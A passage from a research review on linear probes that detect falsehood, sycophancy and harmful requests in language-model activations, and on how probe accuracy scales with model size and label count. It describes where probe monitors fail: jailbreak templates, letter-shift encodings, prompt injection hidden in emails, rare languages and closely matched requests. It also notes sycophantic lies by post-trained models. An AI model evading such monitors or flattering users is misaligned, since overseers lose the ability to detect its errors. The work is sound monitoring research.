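But the joint probe can detect sycophantic lies only if it is trained on labels for them. It shows that a suitable direction exists, not that a supervisor without those labels would find it. This matters for weak supervision because human raters are likely to approve sycophantic answers, so their labels would be wrong on exactly the examples where the general direction and the narrower ones disagree.

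Ying and colleagues also tested how widely different truth directions apply. They fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another, repeating this several times. The first direction separated true from false with an accuracy of 0.85 to 1.00, depending on the domain. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked in one domain but performed close to chance elsewhere. They call this a spectrum, from directions that work in every domain to directions that work in only one.

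The general directions were less useful for changing behaviour than directions specific to one domain. Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of the 8B model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the difference in log-probability between correct and wrong answers. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the questions resemble some of the specific domains more than the mixture used to derive the general direction. Still, the result gives reason for caution about the fourth premise, since the direction that detects falsehoods most widely may not be the best one to train on.

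### One boundary or several

Researchers had already disagreed about whether a single boundary could separate truth from falsehood across tasks. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that one could. They first fitted a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe correctly classified 82% of new TruthfulQA examples, but only 54% on average across eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

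They then fitted probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds of task. With LLaMA-2-7B-chat, accuracy rose to about 70%. Adding more kinds of task generally helped, but ten examples per dataset, about 400 labels in total, worked almost as well as 800. For a supervisor with few labels, this suggests spreading them over many kinds of task.

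Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They fitted probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets, but the biology and mathematics probes did not transfer to other datasets. A probe fitted on six datasets and tested on the seventh performed well below one fitted on the seventh. A more complex probe, which chose among 16 small neural networks, did no better.

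Another test combined the six directions from the other tasks, using labels from the seventh to set the weights. The combination still fell short, so some of the missing information lay outside those six directions. This is stronger evidence than a failed transfer, because the method had access to the correct labels for the target task.

The two studies used different kinds of incorrect answers. Liu and colleagues gave the model correct and incorrect answers, and another model wrote many of the incorrect ones to be convincing. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own mistakes, which it may well represent as true. To recognise these mistakes, a probe has to detect something like uncertainty, and the signs of uncertainty may differ between recalling a date and solving an equation.

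Their results also differ less than their conclusions. A probe with 70% accuracy is wrong three times in ten, and Liu and colleagues' logistic regression probe reached 79% when they added training data from the test datasets. Azizian and colleagues' probe fitted on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the specialised ones. Both studies therefore find that labels from varied tasks help, but that probes still perform worse on a new task. Bao and colleagues also found useful but partial transfer. On general-knowledge questions, 55% of Llama-3.1-8B's sampled answers were correct, compared with 64% of the answers that a probe fitted on simple statements accepted.

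Partial transfer can be a serious problem for a monitor. Azizian and colleagues tried to set a probe's threshold so that, on an unfamiliar task, the probe would accept at most 30% of the model's wrong answers. With the default threshold, the probe accepted 34% of them on average, but at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Their most cautious method accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but also accepted just 24% of correct ones.

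Azizian and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues both use the cosine similarity between probes to support their claim of separate directions. Most pairs in Azizian and colleagues' data have a cosine below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so many of their directions may overlap substantially.

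Plain cosines have another weakness. Activations vary along relatively few directions, and a probe's weights along the others hardly affect its scores. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second. The plain cosine is −0.8, which suggests that the probes disagree, but they give almost identical scores to every example. Ying and colleagues correct for this by weighting each direction by the variation in the test data:

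cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. In the example, the corrected cosine is 0.998. Across their pairs of datasets, the corrected measure explains 98% of the variation in transfer, against 56% for the plain cosine. The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because the corrected cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect there, another whose scores follow it closely will also do well. The correction matters for comparisons of size because the longer activation vectors of larger models have more dimensions in which noise can lower the plain cosine.

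### The sizes behind these results

Few of these studies were designed to measure an effect of size:

| Study | Models | Comparison of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama 3B and 8B, Gemma-2 2B and 9B | Two sizes per family; transfer to harder counting tasks is low in all four |
| Ying and colleagues | Mainly Llama 70B; also Llama 3B and 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B | Yes, as a check on the main results |
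| Azizian and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4 Mini, Llama-3.1-8B | No |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral-7B | One step within LLaMA-2 |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Five models from 1B to 8B in three families | Sizes differ, but so do families |
| Bao and colleagues, transfer to questions | Llama-3.1-8B | No |

Liu and colleagues' difference-in-means probe reached 70.5% on unfamiliar tasks with LLaMA-2-7B-chat and 73.9% with the 13B version. They see a trend towards clearer truth boundaries in more advanced models and suggest testing 70B models. But Mistral-7B, a base model about half the size of the 13B LLaMA, reached 77.1%. Asking the LLaMA models whether an answer was correct also worked better with size, improving from 64.8% to 72.7%. The probe's lead over asking therefore shrank from 5.7 points to 1.2, as one would expect if the 13B model's main advantage is greater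 knowledge.

Ying and colleagues provide the widest comparison. They fitted probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truths and tested them on sycophantic lies. They chose each model's layer by how well probes transferred between kinds of truth, which reduces the risk of catching one model before its transition and another after it:

| Version | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
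| Base | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Post-trained | 0.59 | 0.62 |

An almost ninefold increase in parameters leaves the AUROC unchanged in the base models and raises it by 0.03 in the post-trained ones. Post-training has a much larger effect, lowering it by 0.12 to 0.15. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training moves the representation of sycophancy away from that of other falsehoods, which might help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. They found the same effect in the Qwen models only when they penalised large probe weights more heavily.

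Results from two model sizes cannot rule out a slow improvement or one that starts beyond 70B, and sycophancy is only one kind of lie. Wu and Wei cover many more sizes, but they fit a separate probe for each task, and their main results do not include tests of transfer between tasks.

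## Measurements of harm across model sizes

The evidence that separability increases with model size is weaker for harm than for truth. Researchers have probed many models for harm, but few have compared several sizes of one model family. Common benchmarks are also too easy to reveal a trend, because a probe already separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in models with about one billion parameters.

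### Datasets that leave little room for a trend

Wu and Wei probed Qwen2.5-7B on 26 public safety datasets, including the 14 whose labels a simple word-count classifier can predict. With 32 labelled examples, their all-layer probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on seven of those 14. With the most labels available for each dataset, it scored between 0.898 and 1.000 on all 14. None of them had more than 31,623 labels available, and on some the labels ran out while the probe was still improving.

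These results come from one model size and show that larger models have little room to do better, but a trend could still appear among smaller ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) covers that range with 12 models of 0.5B to 1.3B parameters from four families. Llorente-Saguer trained the probes on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The average AUROC was 0.975 for a difference-in-means probe and 0.982 for a direction optimised to raise AUROC. The lowest score among the 12 models with the optimised direction was 0.970. The separation also held in Qwen3.5, a later Qwen generation, at 2B, 4B and 9B.

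That extension did vary model size, but a probe that starts at an AUROC of about 0.98 can gain at most about 0.02. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts, the standard error at 0.98 is about 0.01, or half the largest possible gain.

The two sources also differ in ways unrelated to harm. AdvBench requests all end with a full stop and Alpaca instructions usually don't, so a classifier that uses only the final punctuation separates them almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation, but differences in style and subject remain.

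AUROC can also hide differences that matter in practice, because a monitor has to avoid false alarms on a large volume of harmless requests. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in units of that width, is

d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, the probe catches a share Φ(d − 2.33) of the harmful ones:

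| AUROC | Harmful requests caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.975 | 67% |
| 0.982 | 74% |
| 0.99 | 83% |
| 0.999 | 98% |

Llorente-Saguer found that the difference-in-means probe caught 71% of harmful requests and the optimised direction caught 80%, slightly more than the formula predicts, although their AUROCs differ by only 0.007. Among models with an AUROC above 0.96, the share caught varied by up to 34 percentage points. Comparing sizes within one family might reveal a trend in this share even where AUROC is flat, but the 12 small models cannot show one because they differ in family as well as size.

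Wu and Wei dealt with the ceiling by making the data harder. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite requests from 31 public sources as ordinary people might type them, and pair each with a harmless request that keeps as many of the same words as possible. An automatic check rejected a pair if the harmful request contained a telltale word such as "illegal" or "steal", or if the harmless one contained a phrase such as "without getting caught". Every minute, a program also counted the words that appeared on only one side of a pair, and when a word's imbalance reached 30 pairs, it listed the word for use on the other side. In one pair, the harmful request asks how to hold a worker to a debt she can never pay off, and the harmless one asks how to help her out of a debt she can never pay off, so "never" appears in both.

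This reduced the vocabulary cues but did not remove them. When the writing ended, there were about 520,000 pairs, and "never" appeared only on the harmful side in 13,896 more of them than it did only on the harmless side. Later edits cut that surplus to 7,377. A separate model flagged about 5% of the pairs as doubtful, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, but Wu and Wei kept them in the data. Probe error on this harder set falls with model size in all five families they tested, and this result is the main evidence of a size trend for harm itself.

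### Emotion, morality and high stakes

*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) is mainly about safety, but it compares models of different sizes on positive and negative emotion. One positive prompt describes a message from a crush who wants to spend time together, and one negative prompt describes someone who promises to meet and doesn't turn up. Teo and colleagues chose emotion because the smaller models had no safety-trained counterparts, and they considered it about as abstract as safety.

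Teo and colleagues first projected the activations of four models, Qwen at 0.5B and 7B, Llama-2-7B and the older OpenAI model GPT-XL, onto the two directions of greatest variation. At the third layer, positive and negative prompts were mixed together in all four. At the last layer, they formed distinct clusters in the models with more than 3,000 hidden dimensions and overlapped in the others. Teo and colleagues then fitted linear probes and tested them on held-out emotions. Accuracy was clearly higher in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions than in smaller ones. They conclude that abstract concepts need a sufficiently large activation space to be linearly represented.

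The jump is weak evidence about harm. Model family varied along with size, and hidden dimension grows with parameter count and usually with the amount of training data, so this experiment cannot show that dimension is the cause. Harmful requests also separate clearly in a model below the supposed threshold of 2,000 dimensions. Llorente-Saguer measured the 0.970 on the base version of Gemma-3-1B, which has a hidden dimension of 1,152. Those requests were easy to tell apart, but the result rules out 2,000 dimensions as a general requirement for abstract concepts. On Wu and Wei's harder requests, error declines gradually from 0.5B upwards.

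*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examines moral judgement in OLMo-2, a family of openly documented models, mainly at 1B, with 7B as a check on scale. It uses a psychological scheme that groups moral concerns into "foundations" such as care and fairness. Probes for 15 kinds of dilemma, each involving two foundations, had a mean accuracy of 94.2%, and the geometry of the representations was stable from 1B to 7B. As with the public harm datasets, accuracy this high leaves little room to measure improvement with scale.

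A third concept leaves more room for a trend. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) covers conversations that could have serious consequences. The probe is slightly more complex than a linear probe on one activation, because it learns how much weight to give each token. It was tested on six datasets, alongside a baseline that simply asks a model of the same family for a judgement:

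| Model | AUROC of the probe | AUROC when asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.877 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.913 | not compared here |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 | 0.929 |

Probe error falls from 0.113 to 0.084 between the two Llama models, a reduction of about a quarter for almost nine times as many parameters. The models belong to different releases, so part of the gain may come from better training. Accuracy improves faster when the model is asked than when it is probed, and at 70B asking is more accurate. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern for truth, where the probe's lead over asking shrank between 7B and 13B. Part of the gain may also come from larger models understanding the conversations better, whether or not they represent harm more linearly.

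### Harm before and after post-training

The lack of safety-trained small models may not have been a serious obstacle for Teo and colleagues, because probes already separate harmful from harmless requests well in base models. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares three base models with their safety-trained versions. Probes had AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 on the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 on the safety-trained versions. A word-count classifier reached 0.834 to 0.846 on the same prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that models learn this separation in pretraining. Their comparison does not vary model size.

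Pretraining produces most of the separation. Post-training adds little to AUROC but cuts probe error roughly in half, from a range of 0.056–0.093 to 0.024–0.054.

Llorente-Saguer found a smaller difference on easier data. Within each of the four families, the optimised probe's AUROC varied by at most 0.013 across the base model, the instruction-tuned model and a version with refusal deliberately removed. In three families, the probe's direction turned by 17 to 39 degrees between the base and instruction-tuned models, but a probe fitted on the base model lost at most 0.010 in AUROC when applied to the tuned one. In Gemma-3, the direction turned by 73 degrees, and the base model's probe detected only 18% of the tuned model's harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 75% for a probe fitted on the tuned model.

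Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, makes the same comparison at four sizes. The data come from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt that it had not seen in training. The table gives the AUROC of a probe fitted separately on each model:

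| Base model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.947 |

Only the last two rows compare sizes within one ordinary model series, because the 7B model is specialised for mathematics. Between 14B and 32B, the base models improve by 0.032 and the instruction-tuned models do not improve. Post-training improves the 14B model by 0.052, more than the base model gains from the increase to 32B. A comparison of small base models with large post-trained ones could therefore show a convincing size trend that came mostly from post-training. The test sets are small, however, and Tsatsos warns that the calculated intervals understate the uncertainty.

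Post-training does not make every safety concept easier to detect. In Ying and colleagues' tests, it made sycophantic lies harder to detect with probes fitted on ordinary truths. Harm is the more encouraging case for the premise that weak labels only have to bring out what a model already represents, because much of the distinction between harmful and harmless content is present before any human feedback.

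### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The high scores above mostly come from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in few ways. Tsatsos fitted probes on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, a benchmark by other researchers. It contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign according to its moderation labels, and 655 that are toxic. Tsatsos added 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the ordinary instructions, but they also flagged about a third of the benign prompts that sound harmful:

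| Base model | AUROC, toxic against benign but alarming | Benign but alarming prompts flagged | Toxic prompts caught with a threshold set on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 29% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 35% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 29% | 34% |

The false alarms show no clear trend with size, and because they depend on the threshold, they are a weaker measure of separability than the AUROCs. The 32B model has the best AUROC by a wide margin, but the 7B model beats the 14B one, and four models from mixed families are not enough to establish whether size is responsible. A classifier that uses only the short character sequences in a prompt, also fitted on XSTest, reached 0.640 on the same prompts, so the Llama probe, at 0.669, detected little beyond the wording.

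The last column uses a threshold that catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The same threshold catches a fifth to a third of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because they receive lower scores. A monitor calibrated on XSTest alone would miss most of them. The base models' probes also raised more false alarms when applied to reasoning models built from the same base models, flagging 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound alarming.

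XSTest can look easy or hard depending on how researchers split it. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.997 on its English prompts with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, far above Tsatsos's 0.878 to 0.931 for base models. They divided the prompts into five parts for training and testing without keeping prompt types separate, so a probe could be trained and tested on different prompts of the same type. Their model had also been post-trained, which accounts for some of the difference.

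Their main experiment concerned language. They fitted probes on English prompts and applied them to machine translations in nine other languages, once with Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples and once with XSTest's safe prompts. With Alpaca, the lowest AUROC in any language was 0.977. The table shows how much AUROC fell when they switched to XSTest:

| Languages | Mean fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
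| English | 0.003 |
| Spanish, Mandarin, French | 0.017 |
| Hindi, Vietnamese, Arabic | 0.042 |
| Telugu, Swahili, Amharic | 0.276 |

In Amharic, AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.561, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. To check whether poor translation caused such drops, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how well they matched the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese matched about equally well, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The number of tokens a model needs per word explains about half of the remaining relationship between the drop in AUROC and how much text a language has online, but with only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the two causes.

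A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results, but it is almost the same size as the first. Larger models often handle rare languages better, so size might well help here, but none of these studies has tested this. The experiment resembles weak supervision in that a supervisor who can judge requests only in English would have no labels to correct the failures in Amharic.

Probes also lose accuracy on kinds of harm that differ from their training data. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline et al., 2025) fitted a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and data theft, using ten harmful prompts per kind and ten Alpaca instructions. It used Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the main experiments on Qwen-2-7B, so it did not compare model sizes. On Llama, the probes' mean accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data of the same kinds. The paper then combined the probes, flagging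 a prompt if any of the 55 did, and tested them on harmful requests from another benchmark and on school mathematics problems. Mean accuracy fell to 0.65, against 0.50 for guessing, even though mathematics problems are very different from harmful requests.

In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined size of the 55 probes' weight vectors. This could mean the model has one general direction for harm. But the probes used the same harmless examples, so some of the common direction may only distinguish Alpaca instructions from everything else.

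*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports the most demanding test, which uses pairs of similarly phrased requests on the same subject, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. A pair might contrast deploying malware with analysing it after an attack. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one by hand. Schwarz fitted difference-in-means probes on AdvBench and Alpaca for five models between 7B and 32B, then tested them on 70 pairs. AUROC fell from 0.996–0.999 on AdvBench and Alpaca to 0.701–0.860 on the pairs. At thresholds chosen on AdvBench and Alpaca, the probes flagged 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and 69% to 99% of the harmless ones.

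The harmful request still scored higher than its harmless match in 83% to 93% of pairs. This can occur alongside so many false alarms if topic affects the score more than intent does. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 for malware, and 5 and 4 for fraud. Both pairs are ordered correctly, but no single threshold separates the classes, because the harmless malware request scores above the harmful fraud request. Even with a new threshold chosen on the matched pairs themselves, the average error rate was 23% to 33%.

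The five models differ in family as well as size, and two are community versions with modified refusal behaviour, so Schwarz does not attribute any difference to scale. Probes fitted directly on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models where Schwarz tried this. The activations therefore contain the information, but the labels have to include close cases, which human raters are also most likely to disagree on or mislabel.

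## Fitted scaling laws for truth and harm probes

The studies above mostly compare two to four sizes of a model family, which is too few to show whether probe error falls steadily with size or levels off. Wu and Wei measured up to seven sizes and used the same method for truth and harm. They fitted formulas that predict probe error from model size and the number of labels, then tested them on larger models left out of the fit. Their work is the best evidence that probe error falls with model size for both concepts, and their formulas can be used to estimate how much lower it would be in a far larger model.

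### Models, probes and pairs

The main results cover 20 base models: seven Qwen2.5 models (0.5B to 72B), four Qwen3.5 (0.8B to 9B), four Gemma-4 (up to 31B), three Ministral-3 (3B to 14B) and two OLMo-3 (7B and 32B). At each label count, from 32 to one million, Wu and Wei repeated the fit three times with different random draws of training examples. They tested each probe on 36,000 examples.

They built six datasets of minimal pairs. Here is one pair from each of the three that matter most for this topic:

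| Dataset | Positive example | Its match |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (the probe detects falsehood) | Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps. | Bruce Darnell served in United States Army. |
| General harm | how do people get cash out of an account they do not own | how do people get cash out of an account they jointly own |
| Policy violation | A chatbot gives out a named man's credit card details, shown with a clause on privacy | The same exchange, shown with a clause on violence |

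The truth pairs come from Wikidata5M, a public table of facts. Wu and Wei make each false statement by replacing the correct answer with one that is correct for someone else. A few spelling clues still help separate true statements from false ones. On the relation "given name", a classifier that sees only the text of one statement reaches an AUROC of 0.85, because a name like Genichi Kawakami nearly contains the answer.

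The other three datasets reuse this material. In the sycophancy dataset, a user tells an assistant each statement of a truth pair, and the assistant gives the same agreeing reply to both. The probe has to detect agreement with the false claim. The jailbreak dataset puts a harm pair inside a public template that pushes the model to comply. One example in five instead puts the request in a simple code, such as shifting every letter by 13 places. The prompt injection dataset hides the request in data that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

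The single-layer probe is a logistic regression. The all-layer probe smooths its token scores over about 16 tokens and uses the highest smoothed score as the score for the whole text. The figures below are for the all-layer probe with a million labels unless otherwise noted.

### Error against model size

On truth, the error for Qwen2.5 falls from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B. Wu and Wei describe the fall with a power law,

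E(N) = A · N^(−α),

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters, A is the error the law gives at 1B, and α sets how steeply the error falls. The fit gives A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Doubling the size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. No model lies more than 0.012 from the curve. Each doubling removes the same share of the remaining error, so the gain in AUROC shrinks as models grow. By this law it is about 0.020 from 1B to 2B and 0.009 from 36B to 72B.

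Error falls with size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, for both kinds of probe.

Probe error could fall with model size because larger models hold more information about truth or because they represent the same information more linearly. If small models stored truth in a curved form that a flat boundary misses, a small neural network should beat the linear probe on them. Wu and Wei tried such networks on 13 base models, using the same layer and token, and the largest network changed AUROC by −0.001 on average, with a spread of about 0.01. At that layer and token, larger models therefore seem to hold more information about truth, and there is little sign that they make information the small models already had more linear. Further training might still bring out more information, as Burns and colleagues found when they compared probes with finetuning.

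As models grow, a single activation vector seems to hold more of the information that a linear probe can get from all layers and tokens, and nearly all of it in the largest models. With a million labels, the all-layer probe beats the single-layer probe by 0.08 AUROC at 0.5B parameters, but by less than 0.005 at 32B and 72B.

### Error against the number of labels

With very few labels, every model is near chance, an error of 0.5. As labels accumulate, the error falls towards E(N), the lowest error that model can reach. Wu and Wei write the error with D labels as

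E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N),

where B is about 3,400 for truth on Qwen2.5. The last fraction is the share of the distance from chance to the model's lowest error that the labels have not yet covered. It equals one half when D√N = B, so a model gets halfway with B/√N labels. On this formula a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share.

The square root came from the data. Wu and Wei first estimated the halfway count for each Qwen2.5 model separately, then replaced the seven estimates with one constant:

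| Model | Weights in the all-layer probe | Labels to get halfway, fitted for that model | Labels to get halfway, from B/√N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21,504 | 8,177 | 4,900 |
| 1.5B | 43,008 | 2,036 | 2,800 |
| 3B | 73,728 | 975 | 1,900 |
| 7B | 100,352 | 2,132 | 1,200 |
| 14B | 245,760 | 846 | 890 |
| 32B | 327,680 | 1,356 | 600 |
| 72B | 655,360 | 243 | 400 |

The 72B model's probe gets halfway with about a thirtieth of the labels that the 0.5B model's probe needs, even though it has thirty times as many weights to fit. Halfway also means a lower error for the larger model, about 0.28 compared with 0.34. This is the most direct support so far for the third premise, that a supervisor needs fewer labels when separation is easier.

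The formula is only approximate, however. The 7B and 32B models need more labels than the next smaller models, and the fitted counts fall 34-fold, but a square-root law predicts only a 12-fold drop. When Wu and Wei let the power of N vary, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 in the other four families and from 0.12 to 0.40 on the other five tasks, so one half is a compromise. Replacing the parameter count with the hidden dimension gives almost as good a fit, so it is unclear from these data which of the two matters.

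With few labels, the single-layer probe does better than the all-layer probe. At 32 labels on the 72B model, its AUROC is 0.28 higher. Its estimated halfway count on that model is 15 labels, fewer than the smallest number Wu and Wei tried. On the 32B model, the all-layer probe does better above about 9,000 labels. These results are for labels that are scarce but mostly correct, and they don't cover a supervisor's mistakes.

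### Harm compared with truth

The size law holds for all six tasks on Qwen2.5, with different constants. The fourth column gives the number by which each doubling of model size multiplies the error, and the fifth is calculated from A and α:

| Task | A | α | Error multiplier per doubling | Error at 72B by the law | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 0.75 | 0.009 | 112 |
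| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | 0.75 | 0.020 | 1,326 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 0.86 | 0.058 | 3,427 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.87 | 0.071 | 2,135 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 0.88 | 0.041 | 111 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 0.89 | 0.064 | 2,388 |

Harm tasks thus have both the steepest and the flattest trends. Plain harmful requests are easier to detect than false statements at every model size, and the gap widens as models grow. Judging whether a text breaks a given rule is about as hard as judging truth at 72B, and probes improve at it more slowly with scale.

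The jailbreak dataset mostly uses the same requests as the general harm dataset, but surrounded by other text or written in code. Under the two fitted laws, the error on jailbreaks is nearly three times the error on plain requests at 0.5B and nearly eight times at 72B, although the absolute gap roughly halves, from 0.13 to 0.06. Error falls with model size on both datasets, but proportionally much more slowly on jailbreaks.

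The number of labels a probe needs to bring its error down to 0.10 shows the same differences. Wu and Wei read these off the measured curves, and a dash means that a million labels were not enough:

| Task | 0.5B | 3B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 560,000 | 1,400 | 460 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | – | 2,800 | 2,100 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | – | 15,000 | 5,300 | 1,300 |
| Truth | – | – | 17,000 | 2,900 |
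| Jailbreak | – | – | 96,000 | 20,000 |
| Policy violation | – | 410,000 | 150,000 | 88,000 |

A 72B model needs about as many labels as one person could write in an afternoon for plain harmful requests, but still needs 88,000 for policy violations. Policy violation is the task closest to what developers usually want, since they set rules for which content to block and which to allow. In the Gemma-4 family, α for this task is only 0.04, and at that rate halving the error would take a model tens of millions of times larger. Some of this slow improvement may come from the policy-violation labels, which Wu and Wei think are noisier than those for the other tasks.

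General harm also gets an easier test than truth. The truth probe is tested on relations absent from its training data, whereas for general harm Wu and Wei separate the training and test data only by individual pair. The pairs, about 520,000 in total, come from at most 184,000 distinct requests, so a test pair can share its original request with a pair used for fitting. The steeper slope for harm may therefore reflect the test as well as the concept.

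The error on general harm at 72B is also suspiciously low. A separate model had flagged about 5% of the pairs as doubtful. If the "harmful" requests in those pairs were in fact harmless, a perfect detector of harm would rank them no better than chance and have an error of about 0.025. The fitted law gives the 72B probe an error of 0.009, and no model lies more than 0.012 from the line. Perhaps the mild requests are still recognisably worse than their matches, or perhaps the probe partly detects differences in how Claude wrote the two sides, such as the remaining imbalance in words like "never".

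### Differences between model families

For truth, the other four families follow power laws too, but with very different slopes:

| Family | Number of sizes | Largest size ÷ smallest | A | α | Error multiplier per doubling | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.133 | 0.405 | 0.76 | 404 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.145 | 0.335 | 0.79 | 1,252 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.147 | 0.216 | 0.86 | 3,427 |
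| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 0.89 | 2,848 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 0.93 | 1,449 |

Qwen2.5 comes in enough sizes to test how reliable a slope fitted to so few models is. Wu and Wei refitted the law on every set of consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes. With two sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and the negative value means the larger model had the higher error. With three sizes it ranged from 0.10 to 0.28, and with four from 0.17 to 0.25. The slope stabilized once the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest.

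By that standard, the slopes for Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 are very uncertain, and both lie within the range that short runs of Qwen2.5 produce. The slopes for Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 are steeper than that of any Qwen2.5 run over a similar range of sizes, so their differences from Qwen2.5 are probably real. The Qwen2.5 runs also show that two neighbouring sizes can show a steep improvement or a slight decline within a family whose long-run trend is steady, so the earlier studies' comparisons of 3B with 8B or 7B with 13B reveal little.

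### How much of the truth trend is knowledge

Because the truth dataset includes obscure people and places, larger models may do better on it simply by knowing more of the facts.

A simple model shows how far this could go. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts. The probe gives known true statements the highest scores, known false ones the lowest, and all the others random scores in between. A random true statement then scores below a random false one only when the model knows neither, and in that case half the time. So

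probe error = (1 − k)² / 2.

An error of 0.18 corresponds to knowing 40% of the facts, and an error of 0.056 to knowing 67%. On these assumptions, the 0.5B and 72B models represent truth equally well, and the whole trend comes from larger models knowing more of the facts.

Knowledge grows fast enough with model size for a gain of 27 points from 0.5B to 72B parameters to be plausible. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. On a scale from 0 to 1, quality rose by about 0.22 to 0.24 for each tenfold increase in parameters within the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. At that rate, it would rise by about 0.5 from 0.5B to 72B, though the comparison is rough because recalling a reference is harder than judging a statement. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026)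 tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on obscure facts. The share of correct answers rose with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation.

The sycophancy dataset partly controls for the growth of knowledge with scale. Wu and Wei kept a fact only if the post-trained 0.5B Qwen2.5 model answered "yes" to the true statement and "no" to the false one. About one in eight truth pairs passed, leaving 71,708. Larger models presumably know these facts too, so learning new facts should matter much less. Yet the error falls faster than on the truth dataset, by a quarter with each doubling of model size. The fitted law gives an error of about 0.15 at 0.5B and 0.02 at 72B. Growing knowledge therefore can't fully explain why the error falls with scale.

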